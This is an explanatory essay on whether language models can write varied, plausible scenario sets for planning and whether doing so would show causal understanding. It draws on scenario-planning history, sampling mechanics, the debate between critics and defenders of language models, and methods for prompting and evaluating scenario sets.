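# Can language models generate varied, plausible scenarios, and would that show understanding?

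## What a scenario is and how a language model writes one

A scenario is a described course of events that leads from the present situation to one possible outcome. Planners in armed forces, companies and governments write scenarios when they face a question too open for a single answer, such as how a small war might spread or what might happen to the oil supply. They usually write several for the same question, which together are called a scenario set. A language model, a program trained to continue text, can now produce such a set within a minute. Some critics doubt that the set can be any good because they think language models lack theory-like understanding, which is a grasp of what causes what in a domain that can be used to work out what would happen under new conditions. Judging that claim requires knowing what planners demand of scenarios and how a model produces text.

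### Scenarios and forecasts

The modern practice goes back to Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked for the military. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) retells the story that the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the word, which Hollywood had dropped in favour of "screenplay", and that Kahn liked it because it emphasised the story more than forecasting. In 1967 Kahn and Anthony Wiener gave the definition that many later writers start from, which describes scenarios as "hypothetical sequences of events" that an analyst constructs to focus attention on "causal processes and decision-points" (quoted in Aligica, *Uncertainty, Human Action, and Scenarios*). Under this definition, "The canal is closed in 2028" is only an outcome. It becomes a scenario when someone adds what closed the canal, who could have prevented it and why they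 did not.

The writer of a scenario claims only that things could go a certain way. This is a much weaker commitment than a forecast, which gives an outcome or its probability and can be judged against what happens. The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, a text that Toffler (1972), in *The Futurists*, credits to Kahn and Wiener's book, states that "the scenario is not used as a predictive device". Kahn and Wiener wanted scenarios to be plausible, but they warned against keeping to the most probable ones, since history tends to bring sequences of events that most observers would have found implausible beforehand.

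The record of forecasts best shows why someone would want a scenario, even though it is weaker than a forecast. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, an article on his work as a head of planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, argues that forecasters do well while conditions stay much the same and fail at turning points, when a company most needs them. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that American output would grow by 2.1 per cent in 1982, but it fell by 1.8 per cent. Three scenarios, one of them a recession, would have given a manager a reason to prepare for a recession that the forecast alone did not, though they wouldn't have shown how likely it was.

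A scenario claims only that its events could happen. If they never do, its writer can still maintain that they could have. This makes a single scenario very hard to refute, so planners have had to find other ways to tell good scenarios from bad ones.

### What planners ask of a scenario

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on a program that generates scenarios by automated planning, takes five criteria from the planning literature. Four apply to each scenario. It must be plausible, meaning that it could happen given what is known. It need not be likely, and planners who follow this rule do not rank their scenarios by probability. It must also be internally consistent, so that no part of it excludes another. A scenario in which an oil embargo stays in force after the cartel behind it has broken up does not meet this criterion. It must be relevant to a decision that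 its readers face, so the same scenario can be relevant for a shipping company and irrelevant for a ministry of health. Finally, it must challenge the organisation by departing from what it already expects.

The fifth criterion, differentiation, applies to the whole set of scenarios. They must differ in structure, that is, in what happens and why, and may not be variations on one base case. Five versions of one story that differ only in wording would not meet this criterion.

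Making a scenario more challenging tends to make it seem less plausible. People tend to find plausible what they have seen before, so some will find a scenario far-fetched just because it departs from their expectations. This affects any study that asks raters to score plausibility.

Planners have long complained that nobody agrees on what a scenario is. To test this, Spaniol and Rowland searched a library of planning literature going back to 1967 for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are". They found 405 passages, kept the 77 that defined the term, and counted the words in them. "Possible" came up 26 times, "plausible" 19 times and "consistent" 16 times. Words indicating that scenarios come in sets, such as "several" and "number", came up 57 times, but words indicating that the scenarios differ ("alternative", "different", "range") came up only 23 times. Spaniol and Rowland conclude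 that planners agree far more than they admit. However, their library came mostly from one school, Intuitive Logics, which uses plausibility as its measure of rigour, and counting words in definitions cannot show what planners check in a draft scenario.

*Measuring the Quality of Scenarios Generated using the Simple Scenarios Technique*, a study of a method common in defence and security work, uses a different list of criteria: completeness, plausibility, relevance, coherence and transparency. This list adds completeness and leaves out challenge. A claim that a model writes "good" scenarios therefore means little unless we know which criteria the raters used.

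### Shell before the oil embargo

The best-known case of scenario planning is Shell's, and Wack gives a first-hand account of it. From 1965 the company planned with a system of forecasts that reached six years ahead and were based on the expectation that conditions would stay much the same. Longer-range studies then suggested that spare oil supply would run out and that power would pass from buyers to sellers. In 1971 Shell decided to try scenarios alongside the forecasts.

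Shell's first set had four scenarios. Scenario I assumed no surprises, like the "surprise-free" projection that Kahn and Wiener (1967) made in *The Next Thirty-Three Years* by extending current trends. In Scenario II, the governments of the oil-producing countries tripled their tax revenue. In Scenario III, economic growth halved, and in Scenario IV, coal and nuclear power gained a larger share of the market. According to Wack, the set covered a wide range of futures and each scenario was consistent, but managers could not use the set because it presented obvious uncertainties without giving them any basis for judging them. A set of scenarios can therefore be varied and free of contradiction even when its writers have not yet worked out what drives the situation.

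Wack's team next considered what each producing country would want. Saudi Arabia had vast reserves, but at the output the oil companies hoped for, it would earn more than its government could usefully spend. Iran could spend the money, but its reserves would start to shrink within about five years, so it would do better to raise prices than to pump more. No country had both ample reserves and ample use for the revenue, so none had a motive to produce as much as the importing nations were counting on.

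In September 1972 the team showed top management six scenarios in two families. The A family began with a disruption of supply, which the planners timed for 1975, when a price agreement between producers and companies was due for renegotiation. In one of its three scenarios private enterprise dealt with the shortage, in another governments stepped in, and in the third nobody solved it and an energy crisis followed. In the B family enough oil was available. The planners built the B scenarios largely to show managers what they would have to believe to carry on as before. One of them, nicknamed "three miracles", required large discoveries in every oil province at once, producers willing to exhaust their only resource for the benefit of their customers, and no war or accident that would call for spare capacity.

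The disruption came in the autumn of 1973, when Arab producers imposed an embargo during the Yom Kippur War. The A family did well as a scenario because it contained the outcome and much of the mechanism, although as a forecast it was off by about two years and had the wrong trigger. Its effect on the company is less certain. Shell (2013), in an anniversary account, describes decision makers who were mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it. But Wack remembers that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios in the months after the 1972 presentations, and that he had to redesign the scenarios. He was also writing about his own work twelve years later, and this famous success has no comparison group of companies whose scenarios had no effect.

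### How a language model writes

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually followed more probable.

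Writing consists of one repeated step, called sampling. The software runs the prompt through the model, draws one token at random in accordance with the probabilities, appends it, and runs the lengthened text through the model again. The probability of a whole scenario is the product of these steps:

P(scenario | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × P(w₃ | prompt, w₁, w₂) × …

where w₁, w₂ and so on are its tokens. Two runs of one prompt differ because the draws differ.

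The user or the operator can make the draws more or less adventurous with a setting called temperature. If zᵢ is the model's raw score for token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

Suppose that a scenario so far reads "The canal closed after a", and that only three continuations are possible. With invented numbers, temperature has this effect:

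| Next word | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| collision | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| strike | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| bombing | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

Near zero, the software takes the most probable token every time, and repeated runs give the same text or almost the same. (Small numerical differences between runs on parallel hardware can still tip a near-tie.)

A draw like this one affects what follows. Once the model has written "strike", words about wages and unions become more probable and words about tugboats less probable. Most draws have no such effect. They decide, for example, whether a ship is "large" or "huge", so two runs can differ at the third word and still produce the same story. Raising the temperature is a crude way to get more variety, because it makes both rare causes and rare nonsense more frequent.

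After learning next-word prediction, the models that people use also go through post-training, which makes them follow instructions. Developers train the model on sample answers and then adjust it towards answers that human raters, or programs that imitate them, score highly. In fields such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the result, they also reward correct answers. The sampling step stays the same, but the probabilities change and often concentrate on one kind of answer. If post-training moved "collision" from 0.60 to 0.95 and left 0.04 and 0.01 for the other two words, then at T = 1 only one run in twenty would begin with another word, and doubling the temperature would lower "collision" only to 0.76. Researchers use the term "mode collapse" for a model returning the same few answers when many are acceptable.

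### A constructed example: the Suez Canal

The question "What could happen to shipping through the Suez Canal over the next two years?" and the four short scenarios that follow are invented examples. The first two scenarios differ only in wording.

- Grounding: A container ship runs aground in a sandstorm where the canal has a single lane. Tugs need nine days to free it. Some lines send their vessels round the Cape of Good Hope, and two months later traffic is back to normal.
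- Stranding: Blowing dust drives a giant freighter into the bank at a point too narrow for others to pass. Salvage crews work for more than a week. Several carriers choose the long way round Africa, and by the next season the waterway is as busy as ever.

The other two differ in cause and in outcome.

- Attacks: Armed groups fire on merchant ships in the Red Sea, and insurers withdraw their cover. Container lines move to the Cape route within weeks. The canal stays open but half empty for fourteen months, until a truce brings the lines back.
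- Tolls: Egypt, short of foreign currency, raises its transit fees twice in one year. Carriers of cheap bulk goods work out that the Cape route now costs them less. They leave one by one, nobody declares a crisis, and the canal loses a tenth of its traffic for good.

A reader can see at once that the four texts contain three stories, but researchers with thousands of texts to compare need a program, and many use embedding similarity. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, and is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The similarity of two lists a and b is usually the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. Unlike a method that counts shared words, this should give "Grounding" and "Stranding" a high score although they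 share few words. But "Attacks" and "Tolls" may score high too, since both concern ships, a canal and the route round the Cape. The score reflects both topic and plot, and no fixed cutoff separates a paraphrase from a story with a new cause.

The grounding story raises a different problem because it resembles real events. A ship blocked the canal in March 2021, and container lines began diverting from the Red Sea in December 2023, as Abdelwahed and colleagues recount. A model trained on text from later years has probably processed many reports of both events. If the model writes the grounding scenario, it may have derived the scenario from the length of ships and the width of a channel, or it may have reproduced a news story without the names. Leakage is the presence of the answer, or text close to it, in a model's training data or prompt. A user who mentions missile attacks in the question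 has also leaked a cause. A leaked scenario can still be useful to a planner, who borrows from history too, but it is poor evidence of understanding. Shell's exercise has the same problem. Wack's article has been in print since 1985, so a model that starts from the facts of 1972 and arrives at an embargo may be repeating the article.

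## The argument that varied scenarios require a theory

The doubt about language models and scenarios comes down to a short argument with two premises.

1. Producing varied, plausible scenarios for a complex question requires a theory of the domain.
2. Language models have no such theory.
3. So language models cannot produce varied, plausible scenarios for complex questions.

A theory in this sense need not be scientific or written down. A harbour master who can work out what a month's closure would do to the queue of ships has one, even if the harbour has never closed for that long.

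The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but a person can accept either premise and reject the other. Shell's first set of scenarios only partly supports the premise that scenarios require a theory, because the set was already varied and consistent, even though managers could not use it. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman doubts that models reason well about causes but still expects them to be good at scenarios. In the debate *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), she calls AI "a great tool for simulating possible scenarios", provided that the strategist already knows which parameters matter, which means that the person supplies the theory.

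Teppo Felin, a strategy scholar, comes close to making the whole two-premise argument in the same debate. He writes that a language model "can say nothing useful about the future" beyond summarising how its training data describe it. But his subject is company strategy, and he does not discuss sets of scenarios.

The conclusion is that language models cannot write good sets of scenarios, so a single model that reliably wrote them would refute it. The weaker conclusion that models do worse than people requires a comparison with people who answered the same question.

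### Felin and Holweg on prediction and theory

Felin argued at greater length that models lack a theory in a paper with Matthias Holweg, a management scholar at Oxford. In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), they start from the point that a model bases its output on statistical associations between words that people have already written. They call this a generalised form of translation, because it turns one way of saying something into another way of saying the same thing. If a model did nothing else, a request for five scenarios would produce one story in five wordings. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) cites their work for the similar worry that models relying on past data may reproduce conventional strategies and reduce diversity.

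People learn from far less language than models do. A child hears about 20,000 words a day, or 36.5 million in five years, while developers trained the models of early 2024 on an estimated 13 trillion tokens. Felin and Holweg argue that so little input cannot account for everything people later say, so people must be doing more than extracting patterns. In their view, people form theories, which suggest what to look for and which experiments to try.

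In one of their thought experiments, a language model in 1633 has been trained on every text written up to then. Someone asks it about Galileo's claim that the earth goes round the sun. The model can judge whether a claim is true only by how often people have written it. Nearly all the texts, from Aristotle and Ptolemy to the popular textbooks, put the earth at the centre, so the model would call Galileo deluded.

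This thought experiment is about what a model would state as true, and a scenario is a much weaker claim. Copernicus published his book in 1543, so the model could occasionally produce a sun-centred scenario. If it did so in 2 per cent of draws, the probability of getting at least one in a hundred draws would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. A minority view can therefore appear in a large set of scenarios even if the model relies only on word frequencies. On Felin and Holweg's account, the more serious problem is with possibilities that nobody has written about.

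Felin and Holweg's main example is powered flight. Around 1900 the evidence was against it. The scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out in 1888 that no bird above 50 pounds could fly, Lord Kelvin declared heavier-than-air flying machines impossible, and the German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in 1896 trying to fly. Anyone who matched belief to evidence would have given up, but Wilbur Wright wrote in a letter that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". They call such a gap between belief and evidence a data-belief asymmetry, and they think new knowledge depends on it.

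The belief only got the Wright brothers started. They asked why earlier machines had failed and split the question into the problems of lift, propulsion and steering. LeConte had looked at how much birds weigh, but the Wrights studied how birds position their wings when they turn. To solve the problem of lift, they built a wind tunnel, tested wings of different shapes at different angles, and found that some of Lilienthal's data had overestimated lift. Because they had a theory of what makes a machine fly, they knew which measurements they needed.

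The example also shows what a theory adds to a scenario. In 1902 anyone could write that people would fly by 1910. Someone who had split the problem as the Wrights did could also describe the steps leading there and say which was likely to cause delays. A writer without the theory would have found it hard to add this. But a scenario writer doesn't have to make the machine fly, so the Wrights' achievement is a higher standard than the task requires.

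Felin and Holweg admit that they picked a case in which a seemingly deluded belief turned out to be correct, and that such beliefs are hard to tell from real delusions beforehand. They also limit their claim to AI that existed when they wrote, and allow that later systems might replicate the human reasoning they describe.

### Replies to Felin and Holweg

Felipe Csaszar, another participant in the debate that Chatterji and colleagues published, answers that people too learn only from past experience. If people can still have new ideas, this limit does not by itself show that a model will have none. Csaszar has in mind larger systems that use language models as components, search millions of combinations, have several copies of a model criticise each other's proposals and run simulations. He does not expect much from a chief executive simply asking a chatbot what to do. He also cites a study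 in which experienced investors, on average, rated business plans written by a model above plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up accelerator. However, investors' ratings show how convincing a plan is, and a model that writes fluently may produce a convincing plan without having a theory.

Karim Lakhani of Harvard, another participant in the debate, disputes the flight example. He writes that the Wrights built on thirty years of other people's research and failures, and that most innovation recombines existing knowledge, which a model can do faster and on a larger scale than people. He grants that models lack true causal reasoning but thinks they should be compared with human experts, who also make mistakes. In a study from his laboratory, experienced dentists missed about half of the cavities.

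In an essay in the same collection, Felin objects that most combinations are useless, so anyone who appeals to recombination has to explain how the useful ones get chosen. Fifty possible causes of a shipping crisis, for example, give 19,600 combinations of three, few of which would make sense together. Felin thinks people choose with the help of a theory. Csaszar points to chess programs, which combine a rough evaluation of each position with a search through billions of moves. But a chess program can learn from won and lost games. Csaszar himself says that strategy mostly lacks such a signal. Scenarios have even less of one, since a good scenario may never come true.

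Felin also mentions models that could be used to carry out the 1633 thought experiment. Researchers at the University of Zurich trained these models, called Ranke-4B, on historical books and newspapers, with cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946. Their training data should contain no account of events after the cutoff, which removes one kind of leakage. In his essay in Chatterji and colleagues, Felin writes that the models reproduce the dominant beliefs of their time and develop no new causal theories. He gives no questions, scores or comparison with people of the period, so the claim still needs testing.

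An informal reply from April 2024, *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig*, addresses the narrower claim that a model has to follow the consensus in its data. Its author asked Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet whether an ordinary table is conscious, and the model answered that it is not. The author then told the model to act as a creative scientist who develops theories to justify unexpected phenomena, and it answered that a table might have some rudimentary awareness. A prompt can therefore increase variety by moving a model away from the majority view. But the second answer offered nothing specific enough to test, so it is poor evidence of a theory.

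### Zahavy on the leap to new assumptions

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that generative AI has mastered induction and is quickly mastering deduction, but has no mechanism for abduction. This division of reasoning into three kinds goes back to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction means deriving what must follow from given rules. Induction means generalising from cases, as when someone who has seen a thousand white swans concludes that all swans are white. Abduction means proposing a cause for something surprising.

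The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that Zahavy qualifies this. He concedes that language models can do ordinary abduction, in which a person picks the most plausible explanation from known candidates, like a doctor who matches symptoms to a disease. But he thinks they can't do "manipulative abduction", which means inventing a cause that nobody has yet described in words.

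Zahavy illustrates this with general relativity. A model learns by reducing the error in its predictions, but Newton's physics left Einstein almost no error to reduce. Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's physics predicted, and astronomers attributed this to a hidden planet, which they called Vulcan. According to The Decoder, Zahavy expects that a system built to reduce error would also have invented a planet. Einstein instead imagined an observer in free fall who no longer feels gravity, and concluded that someone inside a closed lift could not tell gravity from acceleration. Zahavy thinks a language model could probably derive the rest of the theory from that assumption, but could not have arrived at the assumption itself because it has no bodily experience to replay in imagination.

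Other researchers tested part of this claim in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026), using 14 models and 259 formal problems that have a usual answer. Three commercial models gave the usual answer in 106 of 108 calibration calls. When the researchers added constraints that ruled it out, the same models found a correct alternative in 159 of 162 calls. These models can therefore drop a familiar answer when it no longer fits. But the researchers supplied the constraints and left open whether a model could propose such constraints itself, which is closer to what Einstein did.

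Papers disagree about the larger claim. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) calls the limit debated, because laboratory work has confirmed selected predictions from hypotheses that the AI system Co-Scientist generated. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) agrees with Zahavy, arguing that some discoveries require changing the range of possible explanations, which no amount of data compression can do. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) accepts Zahavy's question but doubts his scheme of three kinds of reasoning, since none of them alone accounts for new mathematics.

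For scenario writing, the concession about ordinary abduction matters more than the case of Einstein. Someone who asks what could disrupt the Suez Canal wants causes such as a strike, a war or a grounded ship, and people have described all of these many times. They have also described the oil producers' motives that Shell's planners worked with many times. If Zahavy is right, models will miss scenarios that depend on an assumption nobody has stated, but human planners probably find few of those either. His argument therefore supports the premise that models lack a theory, but only for a small and unusual group of questions.

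### Mitchell on concepts

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has written about understanding in terms of concepts. In a 2023 article on the debate over language models, she and David Krakauer describe these as mental models of categories, situations and events, which people use to predict, draw analogies and reason about things that did not happen. A person with the concept of a blockade can recognise one in a canal or in a parliament where a minority holds up the budget. They can also apply the concept when writing scenarios about a place they have never studied.

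Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review, *Jagged Intelligence*, collects failures that suggest language models do not work in this way. In one example, researchers at Apple found in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse on word problems when irrelevant details were added. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the total, which is 190. In an older case, a neural network that recognised malignant skin lesions relied partly on whether the photograph showed a ruler, because doctors' pictures of malignant lesions often included one.

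Mitchell concludes that whatever world models such systems may have, "those internal models are not like ours". This claim is weaker than the premise that they have no theory at all. A system with an unusual model of the world might do badly on some questions that people find easy but also generate possibilities that people overlook.

The Yale Review essay also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, who holds the opposite view. He holds that a network can only become good at predicting text about the world by learning a model of the world, although he also says that today's systems generalise much worse than people. Mitchell's evidence is compatible with his view, because a pupil who subtracts the five small kiwis may know how to count but have taken the remark about their size for a hint. The kiwi results also come from models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may no longer make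 this mistake.

Mitchell's advice on method applies to any model. She wants AI researchers to learn to design control experiments, as psychologists who study babies and animals spend years doing. These experiments distinguish an ability from other ways of getting the right answer.

### Understanding as the ability to answer what-if questions

A control experiment needs something to observe, and since nobody can observe a theory or a concept directly, philosophers of science have proposed a sign to look for. James Woodward argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that a good explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if its causes had been different, so someone who has one can answer what he calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions. Henk de Regt argues in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its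 characteristic consequences without exact calculations. An examiner can test for both abilities, and neither requires complete understanding. For example, a harbour master might know whether the queue will grow or shrink but be badly wrong about its length.

The introduction to the journal issue that carried the strategy debate, also called *Can AI Do Strategy?*, sorts what-if questions into four levels. It builds on computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation." The Suez questions below are invented.

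| Level | Question | Suez example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What will happen if X continues? | How much traffic will the canal have if it keeps growing as it has so far? |
| 2 | What happens if I do X? | What happens to traffic if Egypt halves its tolls? |
| 3 | What would happen if we did Y instead? | What if Egypt sold places in the queue to the highest bidder? |
| 4 | What model would make Z possible? | What arrangement would keep the canal full during a war in the Red Sea? |

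A person can answer the level 1 question by extending a trend without knowing what drives it, so a correct answer is weak evidence of a theory. The questions at levels 2 and 3 require some idea of why carriers choose one route over another. Most ordinary scenarios need no more than that, while the Wrights' and Einstein's work belongs at level 4.

An examiner can turn this into a test by changing one premise of a scenario. For example, in the Suez scenario where attacks on ships drive away insurers and container lines, the examiner could add that a second conflict has closed the Cape route as well. Someone who understands the situation will change some parts of the story and keep others. The insurers will still withdraw, because the attacks continue. But the lines can no longer go round Africa, so they have to pay for naval escorts, send goods by rail or air, or wait. In the scenario about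 rising tolls, Egypt gains from the closure, because carriers of cheap bulk goods can no longer switch to the Cape route. In the scenario where a ship runs aground, freeing it takes as long as before.

If a model only put familiar sentences together, the ships in its scenarios would often go round the Cape anyway. As in the kiwi problem, the examiner should also add a premise that makes no difference, such as that the canal authority has repainted its pilot boats, and see whether the scenarios stay the same.

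The examiner has to choose unusual premises, because a model could take the answer to a common one from its training data. Some philosophers would object to the whole procedure. John Searle imagined a person who follows a rulebook to arrange Chinese characters and gives sensible replies without understanding a word. According to The Decoder, Zahavy compares language models to this person. Those who agree with Searle mean more by understanding than the ability to give right answers. But if understanding means more than that, the premise that scenarios require understanding becomes doubtful, because the person with the rulebook could produce good scenarios too.

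### What success and failure would prove

If a model writes sets of scenarios that pass every reasonable check for variety and plausibility, at least one of the two premises is false, but the result does not show which. The model may have a theory, or good scenarios may not require one.

Recombination makes the second possibility serious. A model can take a cause from one article and a consequence from another, and the result may be plausible because the people who wrote the articles understood the subject. A critic could revise the premise to require a theory somewhere in the scenarios' history, but not necessarily in the program that assembles them. The revised premise is easier to defend, but it gives no reason to expect language models to fail, because their training data come from people with theories.

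A search of the training data would show how much a model had borrowed. But Mossel points out in *The Refutability Gap* that the data are opaque and outsiders cannot search them, so nobody can verify that a finding is new. Evidence of a theory therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as what-if questions about unusual premises or experiments that look for a world model inside the network. *Can AI Do Strategy?* leaves open whether any improvement in AI's ability at strategy would come from learning to reason about causes or from prediction and search that look nothing like human theorising.

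It also matters how often a model succeeds. Felin and Holweg allow for "random flukes", so one brilliant scenario picked from a thousand would not count against their argument. An examiner has to fix the questions and the number of draws in advance and count every set of scenarios, including the bad ones.

Failure is also hard to interpret. Even if good scenarios require a theory, someone who has a theory may not write them. An expert with ten minutes may list three possibilities but know thirty. Mode collapse may similarly limit the scenarios a model produces. In the invented canal example, post-training left the word "bombing" with a probability of 0.01. The probability that ten runs would include a bombing is then only 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. An examiner who saw ten stories without one might conclude that the model lacked knowledge of the possibility. Yet the same model might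 describe the consequences well if someone asked it what a bombing would do. That question supplies the cause, so the examiner can give credit only for what the model adds.

An examiner should therefore give the same model both kinds of task. If it wrote good sets of scenarios but failed the what-if questions, that would count against the premise that scenarios require a theory. If it answered the what-if questions well but wrote poor sets, that would count against the premise that models have no theory, even though the critics had been right about the poor sets. Failure at both tasks would fit the critics' argument best.

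### What each view predicts

The table's entries are inferred from each position, not taken from predictions its holders have made about scenario sets. "Unfamiliar worlds" are settings whose rules are not in the training data, such as an invented country or game. The views differ least about variety on familiar questions, because several of them allow for it. They differ more when a premise is changed or the world is unfamiliar, because it is then harder for a model to borrow a finished answer.

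| View | Variety | Coverage | Changed premise | Unfamiliar worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felin and Holweg: models restate past text | Low; many wordings of a few common stories | Common possibilities only | The usual consequences stay in place unless texts discuss the change | Poor; familiar stories in new settings |
| Zahavy: models cannot invent new assumptions | High where known causes are enough | Gaps where a possibility depends on an assumption nobody has stated | Mostly correct once the premise is stated | Good if someone supplies the rules, poor if the model has to find them |
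| Mitchell in The Yale Review: models differ from people and are uneven | High on some questions, low on similar ones | Hard to predict from results on other questions | Errors even when the change is irrelevant | Often poor, and worse the more the world differs from the training data |
| Csaszar and Lakhani in Chatterji and colleagues: search and recombination can produce novelty | High with enough search | Grows with the number of combinations searched | Depends on how well the system checks its proposals | Good where the system can score its results |
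| Sutskever in The Yale Review: good prediction requires a world model | High, unless sampling hides it | High with enough draws | The affected parts change and the rest stays | Fair, but below human level |

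## How to draw a set of scenarios from a model

When an examiner tests these predictions, the way they ask a model for scenarios partly determines which view seems right. A model assigns each scenario a probability given the prompt, so changing the prompt changes the probabilities even though the model stays the same.

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of asking a model for answers. In one test, they asked Claude 4 Sonnet 100 times to name an American state. It answered "California" 95 times and gave only one other state. When they asked for several states with a probability for each, it named 20 different states, and California came up 5 times. Someone who saw only the single answers might underestimate how many states the model could name.

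### Repeating one prompt

The examiner can send the same prompt many times, each time in a new conversation, and keep every reply. This tests what the model writes by default. The examiner gives no help beyond the prompt, and no reply can influence another. Each scenario takes one call to the model.

Mode collapse makes many of those calls useless because the model keeps returning to the same answers. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asked for one travel destination in each of 300 calls and got only two different destinations. A single call that asked for a whole distribution gave about 35. *PRISM* (2026) describes the same problem more generally and says it makes rare but better answers harder to find.

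Raising the temperature or asking the model to reason first does little to increase variety. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier work in which higher temperature was only weakly related to novelty and more strongly related to incoherence. In *Verbalized Sampling*, when questions had many correct answers, models named on average 10 per cent of them under a direct prompt and 8 per cent when they reasoned step by step first.

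The prompt should also ask for exactly one scenario. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, notes that current models tend to combine several viewpoints in one reply, which reduces variation between replies. Ten replies that each survey the same six threats to the canal would look nearly identical, although each contains the beginnings of six scenarios.

### Asking for a list or for another answer

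An examiner can ask for five different scenarios in one reply. The model writes each scenario with the earlier ones in its context, so it can avoid repeating their plots. This tests whether the model can make the scenarios different from each other as well as produce them. The method needs only one call, but the examiner has revealed that at least five answers exist.

Asking for a list of scenarios works well. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, a study of 18 open models, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that asking for all the answers at once gave more diverse sets than asking for one or two at a time. But when Zhang and colleagues raised the number of poems per call from 1 to 20, quality fell as variety rose.

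Asking for a fixed number of scenarios also encourages the model to pad the list. The prompt in *Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026) asks for 25 ranked answers but lets the model write "N/A" wherever it has no solid answer left. An examiner could do the same with scenarios and count the N/As. The scenarios in one list depend on each other, so ten lists of five are closer to ten observations than to fifty.

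Another option is to ask for one scenario at a time, each time showing the model its earlier answers and asking for a different one. This tests what the model can still produce after it has used the obvious stories, although the examiner helps by supplying a growing list of things to avoid. The method needs as many calls as repeating the prompt, and each call is longer than the one before. If each scenario is 200 tokens long, the tenth call includes 1,800 tokens of earlier answers, and the ten calls together include 9,000.

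The table gives averages from *Verbalized Sampling* for models such as GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. "Valid answers" is the share of all correct answers that the models named on questions like the one about American states. "Story variety" is 100 per cent minus the average embedding similarity between stories.

| Way of asking | Calls for 30 stories | Valid answers | Story variety |
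|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, repeated | 30 | 10% | 22% |
| List of five | 6 | 64% | 30% |
| Another answer each turn | 30 | 51% | 26% |
| Five answers with probabilities | 6 | 67% | 35% |

Models varied widely around the average for asking again. Claude 4 Sonnet named 20 per cent of the valid answers this way, and OpenAI's o3 named 68 per cent. When asked for a list, they named 60 and 70 per cent. An examiner who used only the turn-by-turn method would therefore have greatly overestimated the gap between the two models.

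### Asking for probabilities

Verbalized sampling means asking a model for several answers and a probability for each. Zhang and colleagues attribute its effect to a post-trained model's tendency to give the most typical reply to whatever the prompt requests. If asked for one joke, the model tends to give the best-known one. If asked for a list, it tends to give an evenly spread list, and if asked for a distribution, it tends to give a spread of answers like the one it learned before post-training.

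The method takes about as much compute as asking for a list. Its advantage over a list is modest on questions with known answers and clearer for stories. In *Verbalized Sampling*, people rated pairs of stories from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Stories written with probabilities averaged 3.06, compared with 2.76 for stories from a list and 2.74 for stories from a repeated prompt. Readers thus found the list barely more varied than the repeated prompt, although it had raised the embedding score from 22 to 30 per cent.

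Asking for probabilities also implies that unlikely answers are welcome. The examiner can make this explicit by asking for answers with a probability below 0.1 or 0.01. When Zhang and colleagues lowered this threshold for Gemini 2.5 Flash, its answers became more varied. The test then measures whether the model can produce scenarios other than the familiar ones when asked.

The probabilities a model states may not show how likely its scenarios are. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's probabilities for the American states with how often each state appears as an answer in a large collection of web pages. On a measure of mismatch where 0 is a perfect fit, the stated probabilities scored 0.14, compared with 0.44 for a list and 0.54 for repeated answers. If a model gives a canal blockage a probability of 0.3, that figure may likewise reflect how much people have written about blockages. *Marginal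 Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) also cites evidence that the probabilities models state differ from the choices they make. Since a scenario doesn't have to be likely, the examiner can ignore the probabilities when judging the set.

### Naming the drivers first

Planners often begin with the uncertain drivers of a situation, the few conditions that could go either way and would change the outcome. They then write one scenario for each combination of the drivers' values, leaving out any combination that contradicts itself. Two drivers with two values each give at most four scenarios, and three give at most eight.

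This method guarantees some variety, because any two combinations differ in at least one cause. It takes one call per combination, and somebody has to choose the drivers, which already involves part of the theory being tested. Shell's planners made progress when they realised a country's oil reserves and its use for the revenue would decide how much it wanted to sell. A model given those two drivers in the prompt would only have to work out the consequences. Good scenarios would then support Hullman's view that AI is useful to a strategist who already knows which parameters matter, but they would not show that the model could have found those parameters itself.

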